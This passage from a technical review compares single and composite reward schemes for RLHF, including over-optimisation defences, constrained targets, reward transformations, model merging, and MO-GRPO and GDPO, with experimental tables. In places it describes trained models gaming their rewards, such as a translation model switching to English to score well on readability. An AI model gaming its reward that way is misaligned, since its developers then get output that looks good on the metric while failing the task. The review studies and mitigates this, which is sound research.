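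Gains from retraining slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at large distances, which the average scores did not show. Each round also requires new labels, which in practice people would have to provide.

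### Defences that keep a single reward

A strong single-reward baseline might also include a defence against reward hacking. Four recent methods provide one while still training against a single score.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the language model within the range of answers the reward model was trained on. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its training data. During PPO, the method checks each token the language model produces against that prediction. If the token had almost no chance of appearing at that point, the method trains the critic to predict the lowest possible return for it. Other tokens keep their normal values. The penalty depends on whether similar text appeared in the reward model's training data, whereas a KL penalty depends on how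 far the language model has moved from its reference model.

The check does identify answers that the reward model is more likely to misjudge. When Dai and colleagues compared answers produced during training with the starting model's answers, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time if every token had support in the data, and 58.1% of the time if some token did not (guessing would give 50%). When they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of three sizes, their method reached a higher gold reward than a KL penalty, a cap on the reward, or ensembles of four reward models that used the lowest score or a variance penalty. The method cannot help when the reward model misjudges familiar answers, which the 75.9% figure suggests is still common.

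Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

[average score of best-of-n outputs − average score of reference outputs] + c · prediction loss

The reference outputs come from the supervised model, and the prediction loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the human choices in its data. Each step samples 64 summaries, picks the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to an ordinary summary's. Lowering the score raises the prediction loss if the summary resembles ones that people preferred, which limits how far the score falls. If the summary resembles nothing in the data, its score can fall with almost no increase in the loss.

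With the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty, PPO produced summaries that beat the human-written ones 40.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary reward. The ordinary reward with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, and the model moved only 9 nats from its starting point, compared with 114 nats in the pessimistic run. On this task, the pessimistic reward replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. Using both together lowered the win rate to 36.0%, probably because training became too cautious. The pessimistic reward did better on film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment, scoring 98.3% against 91.8% for PPO with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty.

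Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes an output more or less likely. They ask how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign. The answer is

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the output's features from the group average

where the features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. Their method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, so outputs with an easily flipped sign have less influence. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average. Then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.2, the first output's advantage falls to 0.3 and the second's becomes −0.5. The method distrusts the unusual output so much that training now discourages it. An unusual output that scored slightly below average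 would get a positive advantage in the same way, so the effect on variety is hard to predict.

The team compared this method with the others on summaries and general instructions. Their ordinary baseline was Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble had three smaller reward models, with about as many parameters in total as the single one, and used their mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. AdvPO, another single-reward method, estimates uncertainty from the reward model's features and trains against a pessimistic score. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that the gold model rated above the reference answers.

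| Task and model | Starting model | Ordinary single reward | Ensemble of three | Behaviour-supported | AdvPO | Sign-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
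| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The sign-robust method had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. Its lead was large where ordinary training went badly, but negligible where ordinary training already worked. With Pythia 1B, its final gold reward was higher than the ordinary run's peak, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched it. The sign-robust method still needed a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods at β = 0.001.

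Behaviour-supported training did much worse here than in Dai and colleagues' own experiments. It beat the ordinary reward on summaries with the two smaller models but lost badly with the two larger ones. Ono and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own version, so their implementation may be at fault. The results for the larger models also come from single runs.

With Pythia 1B, keeping the reward model up to date helped nearly as much as the sign-robust method did. When the team retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples to keep it accurate on the language model's new answers, the ordinary method's win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%. Using both techniques gave 62.3%, only slightly more than the sign-robust method alone. The runs with retraining used one seed, but a gain of more than 36 points from improving the reward is good evidence for the sceptics.

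Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, uses an idea from ensembles but produces a single reward model of ordinary size. It copies parts of each layer of a supervised model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a small network selects some of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, the method averages the experts' parameters, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75 and dividing the remaining 0.25 among the others. It sets those shares using 1,000 preference pairs. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring takes no longer.

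UMM-RM clearly beat an ordinary reward model. A language model trained with its best version, which had six of the seven optional experts active during training, won 36.4% of comparisons, lost 21.3% and tied the rest. But the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline. On one test of helpfulness, it chose the better answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Against a language model trained on the mean of four reward models, the best version won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, while a version with four active experts lost slightly more often than it won. UMM-RM therefore seems to work roughly as well as a mean ensemble and to need considerably less compute to run.

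### When an extra component did not help

Ono and colleagues' ensemble lost to the single reward in all four summary settings. With Pythia 1B, training with the ensemble made the language model worse. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help. With three models, each the same size as the single one, the win rate was 5.9%. The ensemble did beat the single reward on general instructions, but only because its win rate stayed close to the starting model's while the single reward's fell below it.

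These results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles matched or beat single reward models. The two studies used different tasks, training algorithms and penalties for disagreement. Ono and colleagues list the range of settings they tried for the other methods but not for the ensemble's penalty, so it may have been tuned less. Most of the ensemble's results with larger models, including both results on general instructions, come from a single run.

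Together with the other experiments, they suggest that an extra component is likely to be wasted or harmful in four situations.

- The component is redundant. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons mostly repeat one another's judgements. Ono and colleagues' same-size reward models differed only in their random seeds, and combining them achieved nothing.
- The component is noisy or poorly trained. Suppose the main reward is true quality, with a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 0.05, so that 95% of each gain is real. Averaging it equally with a second reward whose noise has a variance of 1 lowers the real share to 79%. The best possible weights would raise it only from 95.2% to 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they paired a preference model with a separate attribute model trained on scarce ratings.
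- The goals conflict. Suppose the scores for two attributes follow bell curves with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ. At a fixed KL distance, training on their equal sum achieves √((1 + ρ)/2) of the gain on the first attribute that training on it alone would. That is 71% when the attributes are unrelated and 50% when ρ is −0.5, even if both components are perfectly accurate.
- The main reward is already accurate. In Joarder and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the smaller model finished with higher accuracy when the reward checked its answers than with the best combination of voting and self-certainty. They did not add either signal to the check, so the result does not show whether a second component would have improved it.

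The value of a defence also seems to depend on how accurate the main reward is. Ono and colleagues found that their method helped most when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and helped less as the data grew. Beyond about a million comparisons, the reward model began to overfit and results worsened with and without the defence, so more preference data is only a limited alternative to a better method.

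### What the single reward was trained to do

Supporters of composite rewards can reply that most of these experiments measured only what the single reward was trained to predict. Usually, one gold reward model labels the comparisons used to train the single reward and later scores the policy's outputs. Training on the single reward therefore optimises a direct estimate of the final score, while adding a component for anything else can only pull training away from it.

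This reply does little to defend ensembles, because their members all predict the same gold reward as the single model. If an ensemble fails to beat one reward model in this design, the failure is real, provided both were tuned equally. The reply is much stronger for composites that cover different attributes. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, suppose training on the first attribute alone raises it by 1 point and lowers the second by 0.5. Training on the sum raises both by 0.5. An evaluator that measures only the first attribute would score the composite half a point lower, although only the composite improved both attributes.

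The 98.3% score for Xu and colleagues' film reviews measured only how positive the reviews were, as rated by the same language model that had labelled the training data. A model that praised every film with the same sentence could score just as well. The tests of the four defences did not measure variety either, so they cannot show whether a well-defended single reward avoids mode collapse.

A sceptic of multiple rewards could argue that developers should ask annotators to consider the missing attribute and train one reward model on the new labels. This may well work, and it avoids a separate component that could be noisy. But the annotators' choices then determine how much each attribute counts, so developers who want a different balance need new labels, whereas with separate components they can change a weight. Measuring each attribute separately would make the comparison between the two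 approaches fairer, but someone would still have to decide how much of one attribute is worth giving up for the other.

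## How much of each reward to pursue

When a composite reward does worse than a single one, the cause may be combining rewards at all, or just poorly chosen weights. Poor weights are easier to fix, since finding better ones only takes more training runs. But a weighted sum also has a limit that no choice of weights removes, and several methods are designed to get around it.

### What no choice of weights can fix

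A weighted sum of rewards trades them off at a fixed rate. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, one point of harmlessness counts as much as two points of helpfulness, however safe or dangerous the answer already is.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C is a compromise that scores 0.4 on both. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A's total is w, B's is 1 − w and C's is always 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. On a graph of the two scores, the trade-off curve dips inwards at C and is called a concave frontier. If C scored 0.6 on both, the curve would bulge outwards, and C would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

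The weights are also hard to set on a concave frontier, because a small change can move the model from an even split between two extremes to almost entirely one of them. If the three answers start equally likely and β is 0.05, equal weights lead to an optimum with 47% A, 47% B and 6% C. Raising w to 0.6 makes A 96% of the outputs.

This limit applies to individual answers but not to averages. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both components, which beats C. Because a model can mix its outputs in any proportions, the trade-off curve for average scores never dips inwards, and each efficient point on it can be reached with some set of weights. A weighted sum is therefore enough, in principle, for developers who care only about averages, but not for those who want every answer to be reasonably safe, because half the answers in the mixture of A and B are harmful.

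### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem with fixed weights. Each component reward stops reflecting quality at a different point in training, so any single stopping point is too late for one component and too soon for another.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small early language model, trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward had two components, METEOR and intent. METEOR measures how closely the reply matches a human-written one in words, synonyms and phrasing. Intent is 1 if a classifier puts the reply in the same category as the human one (such as a question or a piece of information) and 0 otherwise.

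Moskovitz and colleagues averaged six other automatic measures into one evaluation score and used it as a proxy for true quality. Three measure overlap with the human reply and three measure diversity, so the score can fall because replies are worse, less varied or both. The researchers chose these measures because optimising either component reward too far lowered them, and did not intend them to model human preferences.

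To find where increasing each reward component stopped improving the evaluation score, the team trained models on one component at a time, using PPO with no KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its proxy point. They then fitted a smooth surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs as a function of both components, and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. This was 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the two points found separately.

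Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the components. This is plausible because if both rewards favour longer replies, for example, training on each up to its separate limit may make replies too long. The experiment shows that the limits depend on each other, but it did not vary the correlation, so it does not show that correlation is the reason. The highest point is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and no run reached it.

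The joint proxy point then became a target. In the most successful method, training keeps the model as close as possible to where it started while holding each component's average at its target θ:

maximise −KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to R̄₁ = θ₁ and R̄₂ = θ₂

where R̄₁ and R̄₂ are the model's average scores on the two components. The standard way to solve such a problem gives each constraint an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

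−KL(π ‖ π₀) + μ₁(R̄₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(R̄₂ − θ₂)

Each training step changes the model to raise this total and changes the multipliers to lower it. A multiplier therefore rises while its component is below target and falls while the component is above target. In practice, the team squashed each multiplier into the range from −1 to 1 and gave the KL term a weight of 2 minus their sum. Suppose intent is below target with a squashed multiplier of 0.8, and METEOR is above target with one of −0.3. The KL term then has a weight of 1.5, and training rewards higher intent scores and penalises higher METEOR scores.

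A second method, the minimum-target method, required each component only to reach its target and allowed it to exceed it. A third maximised the usual weighted sum but tried to keep each component below its target. All runs lasted 128,000 steps, with five seeds per method. The exact-target and minimum-target methods achieved higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, and the exact-target method finished slightly ahead. The third method did less well, probably because its objective pushed up the same rewards that its constraints held down, which made training unstable.

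The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the score rise faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones, which is the experiment's best evidence that developers should not set each component's limit in isolation.

The comparison was reasonably fair to fixed weights. The team tried ten settings and kept the best, an intent weight of 1 and a METEOR weight of 0.5. It used the same number of runs to find the proxy points. However, four of the settings weighted both components equally and differed only in overall size, so the search covered seven ratios. It also apparently left out the KL target.

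When the team trained for three times as long, the exact-target method was more stable than the fixed weights, which they had chosen for the shorter run. But one of its three runs still failed after about twice the usual training time, when METEOR fell below its target.

In theory, adjustable weights should not reach any optimum that fixed weights cannot. If the multipliers settle at final values, a weighted sum with those values as fixed weights has the same optimum, by the formula for π* given earlier. The method's advantage must therefore come from finding good weights or from the path that training takes. Moskovitz and colleagues favour the second explanation, because training may not reach the solution even with the best fixed weights.

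The approach depends on a trustworthy measure of quality to find the targets, and the sample replies suggest that this one was poor. In one conversation, a speaker says they were rejected by a university they had really wanted to get into. The human reply was "I am really sorry to hear that." The exact-target model replied "What did you do?", which scored 0.65, above the 0.62 for the fixed-weight model's reply. The experiment shows that adjusting the weights can prevent over-optimisation of a known score, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the results.

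### Making every component adequate

Constraints on averages still allow a very good answer to make up for a bad one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead change how each answer's scores add up. They first choose a reference answer for each component and call an answer good on that component if people would prefer it to the reference. The reward model's score R gives the probability of this, and each component becomes the logarithm of that probability:

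u = log(1 / (1 + exp(R_ref − R)))

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the judgements on different components are independent for a given answer, the sum of these transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good on every component.

In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes. Another has a 99% chance on one and a 45% chance on the other. The raw rewards above the reference are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first answer, and 4.6 and −0.2 for the second. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so a plain sum does not favour the balanced answer. The transformed rewards add up to −0.21 for the balanced answer and −0.81 for the other. With β = 1, training on the transformed rewards multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the other's by 1.8.

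The transformed reward is always below zero, and an answer that exactly matches the reference gets −0.69, so exceeding the reference on one component can add at most 0.69. An answer 5 points below the reference on harmlessness gets −5.01 for that component, and its total can't rise above −5.01 however helpful it is.

The same flattening reduces the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors at very high scores. Suppose two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and β = 1, training increases the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably cannot measure it. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. A rare but enormous error, of the kind Kwa and colleagues described, can then raise the reward by only a fraction of a point above the reference.

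When scores are far below the reference, the transformed reward is almost linear, so a one-point gain on one component still offsets a one-point loss on another. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at a level that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. Early in training, the trade-off between components may therefore be nearly the same as in an ordinary sum for many answers. The rule favours balanced answers much more strongly only later, as scores pass the reference.

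The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, so it counts overlapping components too heavily, as a weighted sum does. If two components measure the same thing and an answer has a 50% chance of being good on it, the formula gives a 25% chance of being good on both, when the correct figure is 50%.

The team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with PPO, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and tried a range of KL penalties. A separate evaluator, not used for the reward, compared the trained models with the starting model. At every KL level, adding the transformed rewards produced a larger joint improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness than adding the raw rewards. Models trained on the raw sum usually lost to the starting model on one attribute, and got worse when they moved far from it.

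If a model keeps losing on one of two attributes, the rewards may be weighted wrongly, so this result does not show that a tuned weighted sum would have failed. The transformation also helped when the team trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. Part of the improvement in the composite therefore probably comes from flattening high scores, a method that a single-reward baseline could also use.

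The worst-case rule for ensembles goes further by ignoring every component except the lowest-scoring one, so it would rank C first in the three-answer example. The log transformation is less extreme because it still gives some reward for improvement on every component. Its use of a reference for each component also makes it easier to compare scores on different scales.

### One reward per prompt

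Another option is not to add the rewards together. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models that read text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. Training on one reward often raised that reward but worsened other qualities, so the paper used three: similarity to the original voice, how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe the result, and a predicted rating of sound quality.

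In one version, each prompt got one of the three rewards at random, and GRPO compared all the recordings for that prompt on that reward alone. The rewards are never added together, so their different scales don't cause a problem. Developers can favour a reward by choosing it more often. In the other version, the team divided each reward by its standard deviation across the batch and trained on a weighted sum.

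The weighted sum improved faster and more steadily. With random assignment, the scores fluctuated early in training before they rose. Random assignment has much the same target as a weighted sum, because over many prompts its updates average out to a weighted sum of the updates for each reward, with the probabilities as weights. But each prompt gives information about only one reward, so the updates are noisier, and slower, less steady improvement is roughly what one would expect. Random assignment also doesn't solve the problem of compensation, because scoring a prompt only for voice similarity does nothing to prevent poor pronunciation.

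The comparison measured the three training rewards on 200 validation sentences, so it shows how fast each method raised those rewards, not which one produced better speech. The team checked the final weighted-sum model more carefully. Its voice similarity on Chinese, scored by a separate model not used in training, rose from 0.777 to 0.804, and listeners preferred its recordings to the original model's.

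The weights still involved a trade-off. Raising the weight on sound quality from 0.2 to 1.0 improved sound quality faster but slowed the gains in voice similarity. At 0.2, sound quality hardly changed. *FlowTTS-GRPO* prioritises voice similarity, so it uses a weight of 0.4 for sound quality and 1.0 for each of the other two rewards.

### One model per reward

*Rewarded soups* takes the separation further. Developers train one copy of the starting model on each reward and then average the parameters of the copies:

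θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with λ₁ + λ₂ + … = 1

where θᵢ is the full set of parameters of the copy trained on reward i. The shares λ can be changed after training, so developers can try many balances between the rewards without another reinforcement-learning run. According to *Rewarded soups* (2023), this efficiently produces models with the best available trade-offs, and it can reduce the harm from a reward that fails to capture what people want.

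Each copy can still over-optimise its own reward, and averaging should keep any fault that all the copies share. Copies that have moved far apart may also not average into a model that works well.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, try to prevent the copies from drifting apart. They average the parameters every m steps, give every copy the result, and continue training. With plain gradient updates, averaging after every single step gives

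Σ wᵢ(θ − η∇Lᵢ) = θ − η Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss for reward i, ∇Lᵢ its gradient and η the learning rate. The right-hand side is an ordinary update on the weighted sum. Averaging only once, at the end, gives rewarded soups. The two methods are therefore the extremes of one family, and m decides how long each copy specialises before the next merge.

The team's theory gives little reason to merge less often, so the case for a larger m has to rest on experiments. They derive an upper limit on how far the final model can be from the best one. The derivation assumes that the losses are convex, which is not true for language models. When every reward is used at every step and m is fairly small, one term in this limit grows with (m − 1)², so the limit is lowest at m = 1, which is the weighted sum.

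The experiments covered three tasks with three rewards each: designing molecules with particular energy properties, designing DNA sequences active in three cell types, and summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the average score and a measure of balance, which is an output's average score across the three rewards divided by the standard deviation of those scores. A higher balance means more even scores.

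| Task | Measure | Weighted sum | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Average | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Molecules | Balance | 4.19 | 4.27 | 3.59 |
| DNA sequences | Average | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| DNA sequences | Balance | 3.14 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| Summaries | Average | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |
| Summaries | Balance | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.91 |

Iterative merging had the highest average on all three tasks, although it produced the least balanced molecules of the three methods. For molecules and DNA, the figures cover only outputs that no other output from the same model beat on every reward. They therefore describe each model's best outputs, which are what a drug designer wants, but not its typical ones.

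These results do not show that merging beats a carefully weighted sum, because Ghari and colleagues gave every reward a weight of one third. In the DNA task, the weighted-sum model scored 0.71 and 0.72 for two of the cell types but only 0.27 for the third. If the first two rewards tend to rise together, equal weights in effect count their shared part twice. Raising the third weight is the obvious thing to try. Iterative merging also scored low for the third cell type, at 0.30.

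The summary comparison also gave merging an advantage over the weighted sum. For both merging methods, the team tried seven sets of shares and kept the merged model with the highest average reward, while the weighted sum kept its equal weights. The reward models used for this selection also supplied three of the four measures in the final score. The improvement over rewarded soups is more convincing because both methods had the same choice of shares.

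### Against a well-tuned weighted sum

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, had a similar argument a few years earlier. They had proposed many methods to stop tasks from interfering with each other during training, and most papers reported gains over a plain sum of the task losses. Two studies then set up the simple methods as carefully as the specialised ones. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that an unweighted sum matched or beat the specialised methods once standard regularisation was added. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) found in large language and vision experiments that the specialised methods gave no improvement over a weighted average with well-chosen weights.

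This history is a good reason to doubt a new method for combining rewards if its developers compared it only with equal weights. But in multi-task learning, a lower loss on a task normally means better performance on it, whereas in reinforcement learning a higher reward can mean worse outputs. A method that limits how far training pursues each reward might therefore help even if it is no better than a weighted sum at maximising them all.

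Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair test of this, and the tuned weighted sum did worse in it. The experiment used one small model from 2019 and an evaluation score that nobody checked against human judgement, so the result could easily change with a larger model or a wider search. A similar experiment with a current language model, human ratings and an equal tuning budget for both sides would be much more informative.

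Even if a tuned weighted sum can match the other methods, finding the weights may take many training runs. With five values to try for each weight after the first, two components need 5 runs, three need 25 and five need 625. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that finds its targets during a single run, by periodically checking the evaluation score and moving the targets towards values that raise it. With three components, it outperformed a weighted sum chosen from 15 settings while using a third as many training steps in total. The third component, BLEU, was also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so the higher score is less impressive. The saving in computation is still substantial, and would probably matter more with five or ten components, where few developers could do enough training runs to tune the weights properly.

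## Whether the training algorithm keeps the rewards apart

A composite reward with accurate components and sensible weights can still train a model badly because of how the algorithm processes the total. GRPO, which most recent experiments with composite rewards use, sums each output's rewards and then standardises the total within the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can obscure how many rewards an output satisfied, and because the rewards are summed first, the one with the widest spread largely determines the result.

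### What GRPO does to a sum

When GRPO is applied to the sum of two rewards, the model can learn no more from an output that satisfies both than from one that satisfies only one. Suppose each reward is worth 0 or 1, and GRPO compares two outputs, one of which scores 0 on both rewards. If the other output earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If it earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1.

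Normalising each reward before adding them distinguishes these cases. When the better output earns one point, one reward contributes −1 and +1 and the other, on which the outputs tie, contributes 0, so the advantages are −1 and +1. When it earns both points, each reward contributes −1 and +1, so the advantages are −2 and +2.

GRPO still reinforces the better output in both cases, so the error only affects how much this prompt counts compared with others. A single graded reward has the same problem, since scores of 0.9 and 1.0 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

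Differences in spread can matter more. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, so the advantage has a correlation of about 0.995 with the first reward (10/10.05) and 0.10 with the second (1/10.05). An output that is average on the first reward and one standard deviation above average on the second gets an advantage of only about 0.1. The second reward will therefore have little effect on training, even though both have the same weight. Normalising each reward before adding them gives both a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage.

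Multiplying the second reward by 10 would also work if the spreads stayed the same, but they usually differ between prompts and change as the model learns.

### Normalising each reward first

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general version of this result. In a very large group, the correlation between reward i and GRPO's advantage is

(σᵢ² + Cᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the sum, and Cᵢ is the total covariance of reward i with the other rewards. Their correction, multi-objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), normalises each reward within the group and adds the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Conflicting rewards still weaken each other, as they do in any equal sum.

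The correction makes the units of a reward irrelevant, which helps when reward models have arbitrary scales, but it also removes scales that developers chose on purpose. For example, developers might deduct 10 points for a dangerous answer so that no other reward can make up for it. Normalisation shrinks that penalty to the same spread as a style score, so the developers have to restore its importance with a weight.

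The first test was a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives three rewards. All three reflected the same underlying value of the option, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also included a term that moved against the first. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO, which improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. This setup favours MO-GRPO because the reward with the widest spread is mostly noise. Training on the third reward alone should work even better, since that reward identifies the best option almost perfectly, but the comparison did not include this.

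The translation experiments are more realistic. For English to Japanese, one reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely a translation matches the meaning of a human one. The other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability scores varied more, so GRPO mostly optimised readability. A Llama model learned to answer in English, which scored well on readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's translations to the starting model's. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

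| Target language and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina 3B | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Japanese, Qwen 3B | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Japanese, Llama 3B | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, Qwen 3B | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Chinese, Llama 3B | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

MO-GRPO did best in every setting, but its 88.8% with Qwen is hard to explain because neither training reward differed by more than 0.01 from the starting model's. The judge may have responded to something that the two rewards did not measure.

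Two further checks suggest that better rewards or weights would have achieved much of MO-GRPO's improvement. After GRPO training for Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for answering in another language raised GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. In the second check, the team estimated each reward's mean and spread from older translation data and kept those values fixed during training. This also prevented reward hacking, but the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's.

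In the instruction-following test, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. With Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the starting model the best outcome when rewards conflict, but no separate evaluator checked whether the answers had improved.

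### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same correction. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), has four steps:

1. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt and score every output on each reward.
2. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add them up.
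4. Subtract the mean of these totals over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

MO-GRPO consists of the first three steps with equal weights. The fourth stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. It rescales all prompts together, so it preserves the difference between earning one point and earning two. (The paper gives the advantages in that example as ±0.71 and ±1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

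GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between outputs. Suppose two of three outputs satisfy only the first reward and the third satisfies only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although Liu and colleagues say it would not. The normalised rewards are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they cancel exactly.

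In the tool-calling experiment, models learned to write structured requests to external programs. They received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 82.2% with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

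When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy and produced no correctly formatted answers. One likely reason is that, when all the outputs for a prompt tie on correctness, the division scales up the remaining difference in format. Without it, that difference stays small compared with the correctness reward on other prompts.

The mathematics training used two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school students, with the percentage of responses over the limit in brackets.

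| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in 10, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is better supported for length than for correctness. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter but left every model less accurate than before training.

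Training on the smallest model also partly collapsed under GRPO. GRPO and GDPO both reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered the lost correctness and continued to improve. GRPO recovered less, and after about 400 steps its correctness began to fall again while its longest responses grew much longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate advantages, which is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

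Other teams have since compared the two methods on tool calling, with less consistent results. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same rewards and training data. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two, three and four rewards. Its secondary rewards counted only when the accuracy reward was above zero. The table shows accuracy in percent. The teams used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

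| Experiment | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues, 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues, 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
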